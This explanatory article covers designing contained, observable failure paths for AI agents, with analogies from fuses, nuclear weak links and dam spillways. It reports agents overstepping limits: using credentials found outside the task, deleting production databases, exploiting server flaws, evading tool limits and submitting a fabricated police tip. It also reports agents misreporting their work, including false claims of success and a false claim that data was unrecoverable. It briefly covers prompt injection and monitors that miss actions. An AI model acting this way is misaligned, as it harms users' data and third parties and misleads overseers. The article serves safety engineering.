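# Designing controlled failure paths into AI agent deployments

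## What is a controlled failure path?

A controlled failure path is a route that designers build into a system so that a failure has minor, contained and visible effects instead of causing serious harm. In an electrical fuse, for example, excess current melts a strip of metal worth a few cents, which breaks the circuit and protects the wiring. AI agents raise the same design problem because they take actions such as deleting files, sending messages and spending money. Some of these actions are consequential, meaning that the harm is large or that nobody can fully reverse it.

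### Agents, scaffolds and tool calls

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model only produces text, and a tool call is a short structured request within that text, for instance to run a command, query a database or send an email. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs these calls, stores the model's memory and enforces its limits. At each step the scaffold gives the model the task and a record of everything so far, the model writes a tool call, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or the scaffold stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents, work this way.

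A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong output may be a command that the scaffold will run. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's operational, and they give three reasons why operational failures are harder to manage. First, the agent may be unable to reverse an action such as deleting a record or completing a payment. Second, an unchecked assumption carries into every later step. Third, an agent that goes ahead despite missing information usually leaves no record of what was missing, so a reviewer has nothing to question afterwards.

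Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a test database in which one table is corrupt. The obvious fix is to drop the table and rebuild it. The agent's password has expired, so it searches the project and finds a working credential in a settings file. That credential also opens the production database, which serves real customers, and the address listed beside it is the production database's. The agent connects to that address, drops the table, rebuilds it empty, runs the tests and reports that the repair is complete.

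The case is hypothetical, though researchers have observed its separate steps. *SNARE* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Code opened a settings file outside its task and copied the address of a production database into a migration file, a script that alters a database. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, with a second model playing the user and writing the tools' outputs. In the scenario, the agent's own credential was supposed to fail while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. The rate among agents that saw the credential must be higher, since in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted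 migrations against a production database among the company's internal incidents.

### Four kinds of failure

The simplest way the repair can fail is by crashing. The connection fails, the run ends and the user sees an error message. This is often the least damaging failure an agent can have, and the most obvious. But if the run crashes after dropping the table and before rebuilding it, the database is left without that table.

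In a silent failure, every routine check passes. The agent in the example reports success, and its tests pass. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database held no record of one. On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps, such false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Passing tests are also weak evidence that code is sound. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent security failures in 1,030 runs across seven agent frameworks.

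Silent failures can also last for weeks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 of them over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of them. In one, a logging bug fed an error page to the model, which wrote it up as news of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this fail-plausible. One system with one operator can't establish how common such failures are, but it illustrates why an error message in a log is not enough.

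The third kind is an action beyond what the user asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an action that the request did not authorize, even implicitly, and that either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the credentials along with the junk, and agents in real use have already destroyed live databases. Across about 7,500 runs, the scaffold, meaning the product the model runs in, made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. The product that stops to ask before continuing had the lowest rates.

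Last, an attacker may mislead the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding text in a web page, a file or a tool's output that the model treats as part of its instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer, distinguishes this from accidental damage and worries about it more. Attack success rates now vary widely between products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from tests the company commissioned from an outside tester, Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. None of 720 attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in this mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent.

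These kinds of failure overlap. The lost production table is both an action beyond the request and a silent failure. The cause also can't be inferred from the kind of failure. The agent may have known that the credential was for something else and used it anyway, or it may have mistaken a shared database for a test one. Anthropic lists both as reasons for dangerous actions, alongside prompt injection and a model with goals of its own, and its remedy for all of them is to block the action. A designer can therefore build a failure path without first determining why the agent went wrong.

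### Three properties and one condition

A controlled failure path has three properties.

**Low harm.** *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004), a standard reference, defines a failure as minor when its harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater. A low-harm path replaces a catastrophic failure with a minor one. If the scaffold refuses the production connection and the agent asks for a new password, the user loses a few minutes. Anthropic grades harm on a scale from 0 (a reversible change in the local workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm across a company), with deleted rows in a production database at 7. The refusal reduces the harm in this example from about 7 to 0.

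**Contained.** The effects stay inside a boundary that the designers chose beforehand, such as one disposable copy of the database.

A controlled failure path is **observable**, meaning that a person or program able to respond learns that the failure happened. If a scaffold discards a forbidden write without telling anyone, the failure is contained and does little damage, but the path can create a new, silent failure if the agent goes on to report a repair that never took place.

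The condition requires the path to act before the consequential action takes effect. Avižienis et al. distinguish an error, which is a wrong part of a system's internal state, from a failure, which occurs when the error reaches the service the system delivers. In the example, the agent's belief that it is connected to the test database is an error. It becomes a failure when the scaffold executes the drop command, so the path has to act before then. An alarm that goes off a minute later is useful, but it is too late to save the table. A backup can qualify if it existed before the command ran and the command could not reach it.

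A controlled failure path changes what happens after an agent makes an error, on the assumption that some errors will occur. Preventing errors is a separate task, done through better models, clearer instructions and testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction by treating safety as bounded harm when failures occur, separately from whether the agent behaves consistently.

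### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational

Engineers have older terms for where a failure should lead. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *fail safe* system as one that prevents damage to specified property, data or life when it fails, though the failure might still compromise security. A railway semaphore signal is fail-safe because its arm drops to "stop" if the cable snaps. NIST defines a *fail secure* system as one that keeps its secure state when it fails, though the failure might still cause damage. An electronic lock that stays shut in a power cut is fail-secure, but it could trap people in a fire.

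Some systems cannot stop when a fault occurs. An aircraft a few seconds from the runway in fog needs a fail-operational landing system, which keeps working after a fault. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European rules for landing in poor visibility, requires that total loss of such a system below a set height be "extremely remote". After a first fault, the system may fall back to fail-passive operation, in which it must detect and neutralize nearly any further fault before that fault significantly disturbs the flight path.

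Most coding agents can simply stop, which makes their case easier than the aircraft's, but the first two aims can still conflict. If the program that checks tool calls goes down in the middle of a database repair, a fail-secure scaffold refuses every further call. This prevents a credential leak but leaves the table half rebuilt. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a leaked credential or a half-rebuilt table is worse.

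### What a path is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a task goes wrong and *r* the share of those failures that take the path. A failure costs *c* on the path and *C* off it. The path will sometimes also stop work when nothing was wrong; call the rate of these false trips among sound tasks *f*, and the cost of each *k*. The expected cost per task is then

E = p[rc + (1 − r)C] + (1 − p)fk

Suppose an agent fails on one task in a hundred (*p* = 0.01), and a failure costs $50,000 off the controlled failure path but $50 on it. Suppose also that the path is triggered by mistake on 5% of tasks without a failure, and that each false trip costs $20 of someone's time.

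| Share of failures caught (*r*) | Failures on the path | Failures that leak past it | False trips | Total per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No path | $0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 0.90 | $0.45 | $50 | $0.99 | about $51 |
| 0.99 | $0.50 | $5 | $0.99 | about $6.50 |

At *r* = 0.9, the leak (the failures the path misses) accounts for 97% of the remaining cost. Catching one more percentage point of failures saves about $5 per task, while raising the path's cost tenfold, to $500 a failure, adds only about $4. A designer with these numbers should therefore accept a clumsy, expensive path if it catches even one more failure in a hundred. Prevention alone would have to cut the failure rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 1,000 to match the path that catches 90%.

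False trips matter when the stakes are low. With the other numbers unchanged and *r* at 0.9, the path saves money only if an uncontrolled failure costs more than about $160, so a gate in front of every edit to a scratch file would lose money.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure, dividing the probability of catastrophe without a control by the probability with it. If every leaked failure is a catastrophe, that ratio is 1/(1 − r), which is 10 for the path that catches 90% of failures and 100 for the one that catches 99%. The paper uses "agent failure path" differently, to mean the sequence of components through which a fault spreads towards harm.

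In its first published tests, Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. These rates are per action, but the formula uses rates per task. If false blocks were independent, a task with 13 checked actions would have about a 5% chance of at least one, which is the figure used above. Taking *r* as 0.83, the share of overeager actions caught, gives a cost of about $86 per task. With only 52 such actions in the test, sampling error alone could put the cost anywhere from about $50 to $150. The $20 for a false trip is probably too high here, because the agent usually finds another approach after a refusal without a person stepping in.

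The formula also treats some varying quantities as fixed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. Rare disasters therefore dominate the average, *C*, and a team that has seen only small losses so far will set it too low. An attack also makes *r* unstable, because the attacker looks for whatever the path misses.

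The estimate of *r* may be the hardest number to trust, because a team bases it on the failures it knows about. Silent failures that get past the path aren't counted, so the estimate comes out too high. A path can even be broken without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 automated checks that had been running empty commands for months.

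## Where do the failures of deployed agents end up?

Coding agents have destroyed live databases and project files several times since July 2025. Where the cause is known, there was no safeguard outside the model to stop the agent. Three of the owners later recovered all or most of their data. Other failures end up in systems that belong to strangers. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of these, including a false murder tip that sat in police records for 81 days before the police learned of it.

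### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze, but only by telling the agent not to touch anything, and it deleted his production database anyway. As the software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback and got his data back. If he had believed the agent's false report, he would have lost the data permanently.

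A few days later, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lost a user's files after being asked to move the contents of a folder into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent moved the files as if it had worked. Each move destroyed a file, probably because moving a file to a missing folder can simply rename it, so that every file overwrites the one before. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete, although the folder would also have been empty if the files had been lost. When the user asked for the files back, the agent could not help, because its own record placed them in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to come from outside the agent, since the mistake that caused the damage also interferes with the agent's attempts to repair it.

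PocketOS, which makes booking and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies, lost its production database on April 24, 2026, much as in the hypothetical repair in the previous section. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task.

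PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway didn't limit which operations its tokens allowed, so this one could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's interface deleted the volume holding the production data without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, all within nine seconds.

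Cursor and PocketOS had each given the agent written rules against this. The rule that the agent later quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Its purpose plainly covered the deletion, but its wording did not, because the agent deleted the storage volume through a web request rather than through git, a program that tracks versions of code. Crane also points to Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop tool calls from destroying production environments. He does not establish whether those guardrails were on or could have recognized this request.

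The agent's written "confession" got much of the attention. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details the chatbot supplied. This seems right, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation from the conversation, and that explanation may not be the real cause. The request that deleted the volume is better evidence, and it shows what the token could do regardless of the agent's reasons.

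Accounts also differ on who was to blame. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to production. The two accounts can be reconciled, because PocketOS left a powerful credential where the agent could read it, and Railway gave no warning that it was powerful.

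When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Rental companies had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were, so Crane spent Saturday helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS recovered its data two days later, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* also reports an eventual recovery. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore the data within an hour of engaging with Crane's thread. That is hard to reconcile with Crane's statement that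 he alerted the same executive within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. A separate copy, or storage that Railway had not yet erased, must have survived, but PocketOS didn't know about it, and for over a day Railway could not promise that it would work.

In the July 2026 case, the developer of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, and ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma wipes a scratch database and rebuilds it from a folder of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the scratch database.

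Prisma then worked as designed and reset all 22 tables, removing users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the folder of past changes was out of date and did not include them. The command's name, `migrate diff`, suggests a harmless comparison, so a filter looking for words like "drop" or "delete" would have let it through. A database account without the right to delete tables would have prevented the reset. Antipov attributes the loss partly to the agent having no isolated environment, no restricted role and no step at which a person had to confirm.

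Within minutes the agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. This was much better behavior than the Replit agent's, though it came too late to save the data. Backups and copies elsewhere restored most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

The largest reported file loss is also the least certain. In September 2026, a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The speed is believable, since one recursive delete command can work that fast. But TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* repeats the claim from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and describes the deletion as alleged. The claim is weak evidence about which safeguards failed, so the comparison below excludes it.

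### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups unintended actions by Claude models into four categories. The models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other organizations' servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit in their own web tool. Park's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), gives an example of the first category. Claude Mythos Preview needed a public tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis. When the tool returned an error, the model extracted the site's code and used a flaw in it to run the calculation on the server. Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing old transcripts,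 a search it began in July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many of the cases came from evaluations, and as far as Anthropic knows, none involved customer data.

The police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. On July 18, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that there was no such witness and that the page did not even describe a suspect. As at PocketOS, the written rules did not cover the action that caused the failure. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out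 personal data, buying anything or making "destructive" submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms in general.

According to Anthropic, Claude was apparently just producing example content. That may be true, but the police received a first-person account of a sighting with nothing to mark it as an example.

The reported ten-week delay is accurate. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP report based on the police statement, gives these dates, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) confirms that the police knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them. The 72-day delay was longer than any of the 22 silent failures that Wu documented. Anthropic says it notified the police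 as soon as it had finished its technical review. But it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it evidently knew enough by then to act internally.

The direct harm was small because the police department's email system marked the notification as spam and nobody forwarded the tip to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that nothing on Anthropic's side caught it. The spam filter limited the harm but also hid the failure. An officer who read the tip might have wasted time on it, but might also have asked where it came from.

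The delay also left a fabricated witness statement in the records of a real homicide case, where nobody knew to disregard it, and the test that produced it stayed in use until September 28. According to press reports that Novaknown cites, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August. All were incomplete, and the government processed none. Finding the tip in July might not have prevented these applications, which may have come from a different test, but it would have given Anthropic a reason to check every test that could reach a live form. After the review, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

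### Instructions without enforcement

| Incident | Safeguard, and its kind | Why it did not act | Time to harm | Who noticed | What limited or repaired the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Code freeze (instruction) | Nothing enforced it | Unclear | Owner | Rollback, against the agent's advice |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Agent's own check (neither) | It looked only at the old folder | Unclear | User | The agent's attempt at repair failed |
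| PocketOS, April 2026 | Rules on destructive commands (instruction) | Agent ignored their purpose; token had no limits | 9 seconds | Owner, within 10 minutes | Old backup, then recovery with Railway's help |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | No effective barrier to production | Agent had full access | About 10 minutes | The agent | Backups and surviving copies |
| Police tip, July 2026 | List of forbidden actions (instruction) | Forms were not on the list | One submission | Anthropic, after 72 days | Police spam filter |

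None of the incidents in the table had an enforced limit on the destructive step. Railway required a token, but any valid one would work. These incidents are therefore good evidence that instructions alone are a poor safeguard, but they provide almost no evidence about how well enforced limits work.

They also suggest that a person watching the agent could have done little. Nine seconds is not enough time to read a command, understand it and interrupt it. Ten minutes might be, but the Opus 5 developer would have had to know that a comparison command could erase a database. A rollback or a copy that survived the agent's mistake helped instead. A later section, "Which agent actions can be undone?", covers how to arrange this beforehand.

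### What incident reports leave out

People rarely write about failures that do little harm. An owner is unlikely to post on Reddit that a scaffold blocked a production connection and the agent asked for a new password. This selection bias can be large. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times, a controlled failure path catches 990 of the failures, and the other 10 do serious harm. If owners publicize half of the serious failures and one in a thousand of the caught ones, the public hears of about six failures, five of them serious. Estimating *r*, the share of failures that the path catches, from those reports would give about 0.17, when the true figure is 0.99.

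Public reports are also biased in the other direction, because nobody reports a failure that nobody has noticed. The police tip would not be on any list if Anthropic had not gone back through its transcripts. So public incidents overstate the share of known failures that end badly and miss an unknown number of unnoticed ones. I would not trust any overall failure rate derived from them. Researchers have coded larger sets, including one of 1,213 AI incidents discussed in the section on stopping agents, but collecting more public reports does not remove either bias.

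It helps that vendors can search their own records, but what they find depends on where they look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic later discovered a fourth while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as severe. BTW Media argues against dividing three by 141,000 to get a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test, configuration and date. All four incidents also came from tests by one outside partner, in which a configuration error connected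 the agents to the internet, so that rate would mostly reflect how often the error occurred.

Individual reports can also make outcomes look worse than they were. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records "significant data loss" but omits the later recovery. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organizations affected by Claude's actions, but Anthropic says only that it briefed the White House. Anyone using such entries to measure how failures end would have to follow each case for at least several days. A company estimating its own *r* would need to log refusals and harmless stops as carefully as disasters.

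## How do engineers make a cheap part fail first?

Engineers make one part of a machine, called a sacrificial component, weaker than the rest so that it breaks before anything expensive does. In a snow blower, for example, a small metal pin joins the drive shaft to the auger, the steel screw that gathers the snow. If the auger jams on a stone, the pin snaps, preventing damage to the gearbox. The owner can then replace the pin and keep using the machine.

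Engineers set the force at which such a shear pin breaks by choosing its diameter and alloy, and they give it a brittle temper so that it snaps cleanly instead of bending. The pin also has to resist fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated loads cause, because a cracked pin breaks below its set force. An electrical fuse carries its rated current indefinitely and melts faster the further the current rises above that rating. In both devices, the cheap part responds directly to what threatens the expensive part, which is force for the pin and current for the fuse.

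### Weak links in nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons must ensure that parts fail in the right order in a fire or a plane crash. In a US weapon, a barrier isolates the firing circuits, and the arming signal can pass only through strong links. These are robust switches, usually motor-driven, that close only on a signal pattern that is very unlikely to arise by accident. But a severe fire could damage a strong link so that it lets a stray signal through. Designers therefore add weak links, such as a capacitor that the weapon cannot fire without. The capacitor stops working at a known temperature, and should fail while the strong link is still intact.

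The risk that this goes wrong is called the probability of loss of assured safety. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure Modes* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) defines it as the likelihood that the strong links fail before the weak links have disabled the weapon. The report comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. This is not the probability of a detonation, because a failed strong link makes accidental operation possible but does not cause it.

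The weak link must also fail permanently, because a strong link damaged by fire stays damaged. If the capacitor recovered as it cooled, the weapon would work again with nothing to block a stray signal.

When a system has several strong links and several weak links, the risk depends on how the designers connect them. To check their calculations, Helton and colleagues give every link the same failure properties, which reduces the problem to counting. In the table, *s* is the number of strong links and *w* is the number of weak links.

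| Safety is lost if | Probability | One of each | Two of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the last strong link fails before the first weak link | *w*!*s*!/(*w* + *s*)! | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| the first strong link fails before the first weak link | *s*/(*w* + *s*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the last strong link fails before the last weak link | *w*/(*w* + *s*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the first strong link fails before the last weak link | 1 − *w*!*s*!/(*w* + *s*)! | 1/2 | 5/6 |

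In the top row, a signal has to pass every strong link and one failed weak link disables the weapon, so doubling the links cuts the risk from 1/2 to 1/6. In the bottom row, one failed strong link lets the signal through and the weapon stays live until every weak link has failed, so doubling the links raises the risk from 1/2 to 5/6.

### The ordering condition

In practice, engineers make the weak part much weaker than the part it protects. Suppose both face the same rising load. Let *W* be the load at which the weak part fails and *P* the load at which the protected part fails. Copies of the same part vary, so treat *W* and *P* as independent normal variables with means μw and μp and standard deviations σw and σp.

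The protected part fails first if *P* is less than *W*, or in other words if *P* − *W* is negative. That difference is also normal, with mean μp − μw and variance σw² + σp². The probability of the wrong order is therefore

Φ((μw − μp)/√(σw² + σp²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a weak part that fails at 100 ± 10 and a protected part that fails at 150 ± 15, with the second number in each pair the standard deviation. The gap of 50 is about 2.8 times the combined spread of 18, so the protected part fails first about 0.3% of the time.

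Suppose the owner gets tired of replacing the weak part and fits one that fails at 130 ± 10. The gap shrinks to 20, and the protected part fails first about 13% of the time. But the stronger part also avoids needless breaks. If ordinary work sometimes pushes the load to 80, about 2% of the original weak parts would break at that load with nothing wrong, and almost none of the stronger ones would.

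| | Weak part | Protected part | Protected part fails first | Weak part fails at a load of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As designed | 100 ± 10 | 150 ± 15 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Stronger weak part fitted | 130 ± 10 | 150 ± 15 | 13% | under 0.001% |
| Weak part ages | 80 ± 10 | 150 ± 15 | 0.005% | 50% |
| Protected part ages | 100 ± 10 | 120 ± 15 | 13% | 2% |
| Both lose 20% of their strength | 80 ± 8 | 120 ± 12 | 0.3% | 50% |

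As the protected part ages, the weak part becomes less certain to fail first. Ageing in the weak part makes that order more reliable but also makes false trips common. When both parts lose strength in proportion, the probability that the weak part fails first doesn't change, so someone who checked only that probability would miss the false trips.

A cause that affects both parts can change how likely they are to fail in the wrong order. A bad batch of steel weakens both together, so the cheap part still tends to fail first. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two strengths, the 0.3% chance of the wrong order falls to about 0.008%. This is one reason weapon designers place weak links next to the strong links they back up, where the same fire heats both. Other causes move the strengths in opposite directions. Rust, for instance, might seize a pin in its hole while thinning the shaft it protects.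 At a correlation of −0.5, the 0.3% rises to about 1.1%.

Shared causes of failure are most dangerous when a design relies on several copies of a part. If two weak parts each fail to break 1% of the time, independently, both will fail to break in 1 in 10,000 cases. If one manufacturing defect causes all of those failures, both will fail to break in 1 in 100. Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, raises this concern about a whole stockpile of weapons. The limits in force assumed that weapons fail independently, but ageing could degrade many of them in the same way.

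The formula also requires both parts to share a load, which may not be the case even for a weapon in a fire. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2004) uses temperature as the load. In an example from the 2013 report, however, heat breaks the weak link and pressure breaks the three strong links, at a level that depends on temperature. The links' strengths have no common scale, so the calculation compares failure times. For one link of each kind, it multiplies the chance that the strong link fails at a given moment by the chance that the weak link has not failed yet, then adds up the results over the whole fire. *Margins associated with loss of assured safety* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry) therefore defines the safety margin as the time when the strong links fail minus the time when the weak links fail.

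All of these results depend on knowing the parts' strengths. If the protected part's true mean strength is 120 but its designer believes it is 150, the designer will calculate a risk of 0.3% when the true risk is 13%. The 2013 report accounts for this kind of uncertainty by repeating its calculation for 100 different sets of assumptions, which gives a range of answers instead of a single number.

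### Silver Lake Dam, 2003

A sacrificial part can fail first, as intended, and still cause a disaster. Silver Lake, in northern Michigan, stores water for hydroelectric plants further down the Dead River. FERC, the US regulator of hydroelectric dams, reports in *Silver Lake Dam, Dead River Project No. 10855* that the dam's spillway could pass no more than 20% of the flood the dam was required to withstand. So in the fall of 2002 the owner replaced one of the lake's dikes with a fuse plug, an earth bank designed to wash away in an extreme flood and let the water out through a side channel before it can destroy the main dam. This one was about 8 feet high and 250 feet long.

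The plug washed out on May 14, 2003, in a much smaller flood than its designers intended. *Silver Lake Dam* (Hendron, Pinto and Duncan, 2003) puts the initial flow at about 5,000 cubic feet per second. The water then cut down through the channel beneath the plug and back into the lake, and the flow rose to between 30,000 and 32,000. Nearly the whole reservoir emptied. The flood destroyed a smaller dam downstream, shut a power station and did nearly $100 million of damage. More than 1,700 people evacuated under emergency plans that worked well, and nobody died.

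The plug was set to wash out at too low a water level. Water was supposed to start cutting through it at pilot channels, shallow notches in its top. The case study *Silver Lake Dam (Michigan, 2003)* attributes the early washout to the height of these notches, which were lower than the fixed crest of the concrete spillway. The plug would therefore always wash out before most of the spillway came into use. One bay of the spillway had a lower crest, but operators had left in boards that raised it above the notches. They had also opened the dam's low-level outlet only slightly, although the design assumed it would be fully open. FERC's *Silver Lake Fuse Plug Activation, Dead River Project, P-10855* (2004) notes that not all the parties understood these operating rules.

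In its initial report, FERC (2003) found that only 1 to 3 inches of water had entered a pilot channel, and could not be sure that overtopping had started the washout.

The route beyond the plug was worse because the plug stood on sand, with no concrete slab or other hard base to stop the erosion at the bottom of the bank. FERC's 2004 summary calls this the root cause of the lake's release. An independent panel reporting to FERC (2003) described the event as effectively a breach at the plug's foundation instead of at the main dam. The owner had added a new way for the lake to escape that a smaller flood could open.

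Under the cost formula in the first section, catching more failures is better even if the path is clumsy. This holds only while a failure that follows the path costs far less than one that doesn't. At Silver Lake, the path cost far more than its designers expected.

### Oroville Dam, 2017

Oroville Dam, in California, is the tallest dam in the United States. A gated concrete chute carries ordinary floods down to the river. Next to the chute is an emergency spillway, where water can flow over a long, low concrete wall, called a weir, onto a natural hillside. The designers expected water to erode the hillside if the lake rose above the weir, but not to threaten the weir itself.

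The concrete chute broke up on February 7, 2017. Operations staff and executives worried that debris in the river would back water up into the power station, so the state's water department limited the flow down the chute and let the lake rise. The department's dam engineers and geologists argued against this. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) later found that the water level at the power station was already falling when managers cut the flow again on February 10, a finding that surprised people involved in the decision.

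On February 11, water went over the emergency weir for the first time since the dam opened almost 50 years earlier. The flow peaked at about 12,500 cubic feet per second, less than 4% of the spillway's stated capacity. The hillside eroded far more deeply than expected, and the erosion moved uphill towards the weir. If the weir had toppled, it would have released a flood, so the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave. Operators then opened the gates of the broken chute wide to lower the lake, and the weir held.

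The department had enough information to know that the rock could erode. A 1962 geology report described deep, irregular weathering and recommended protecting the rock wherever erosion would be critical. In 2005, after outside groups questioned the spillway's safety, the department replied in a memo that the bedrock "will not erode", though the attached drilling records showed deep weathering in places. A 2009 study used an estimate of 3 to 4 feet of erodible material, though its own table listed soil and weathered rock to depths of up to 36.5 feet. A 2014 safety review accepted the mistaken view that little of the ground could erode.

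The chute and the emergency spillway also failed because they stood on poor rock that reviewers had described as good. The emergency route therefore had the same weakness as the route it was meant to replace.

Even a trial with a small flow could have damaged the spillway. The forensic team cites a 1990 report for the US Army Corps of Engineers, which found severe erosion in other unlined spillways at less than 10% of their maximum design floods. At low flow, water dropping over a step in the rock lands close to the foot of the step and undercuts it, whereas at high flow it lands further out. A partial load can therefore damage an emergency route more than a full one.

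### El Al Flight 1862, 1992

Boeing hung each 747 engine from a strut called a pylon and fastened the pylon to the wing with hollow fuse pins that were weaker than the metal around them. Under an extreme load, as in a crash landing, the pins should break and release the engine before it tears open the fuel tank in the wing.

On October 4, 1992, an El Al 747 freighter was climbing away from Amsterdam when the inner engine on its right wing broke off, struck the outer engine and knocked it off too. The collision stripped much of the wing's leading edge and disabled two of the four hydraulic systems. Eight minutes later, the crew lost control while slowing to land, and the plane hit an apartment building. The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report 92-11, El Al Flight 1862* (1994) counts 47 deaths, 43 of them on the ground.

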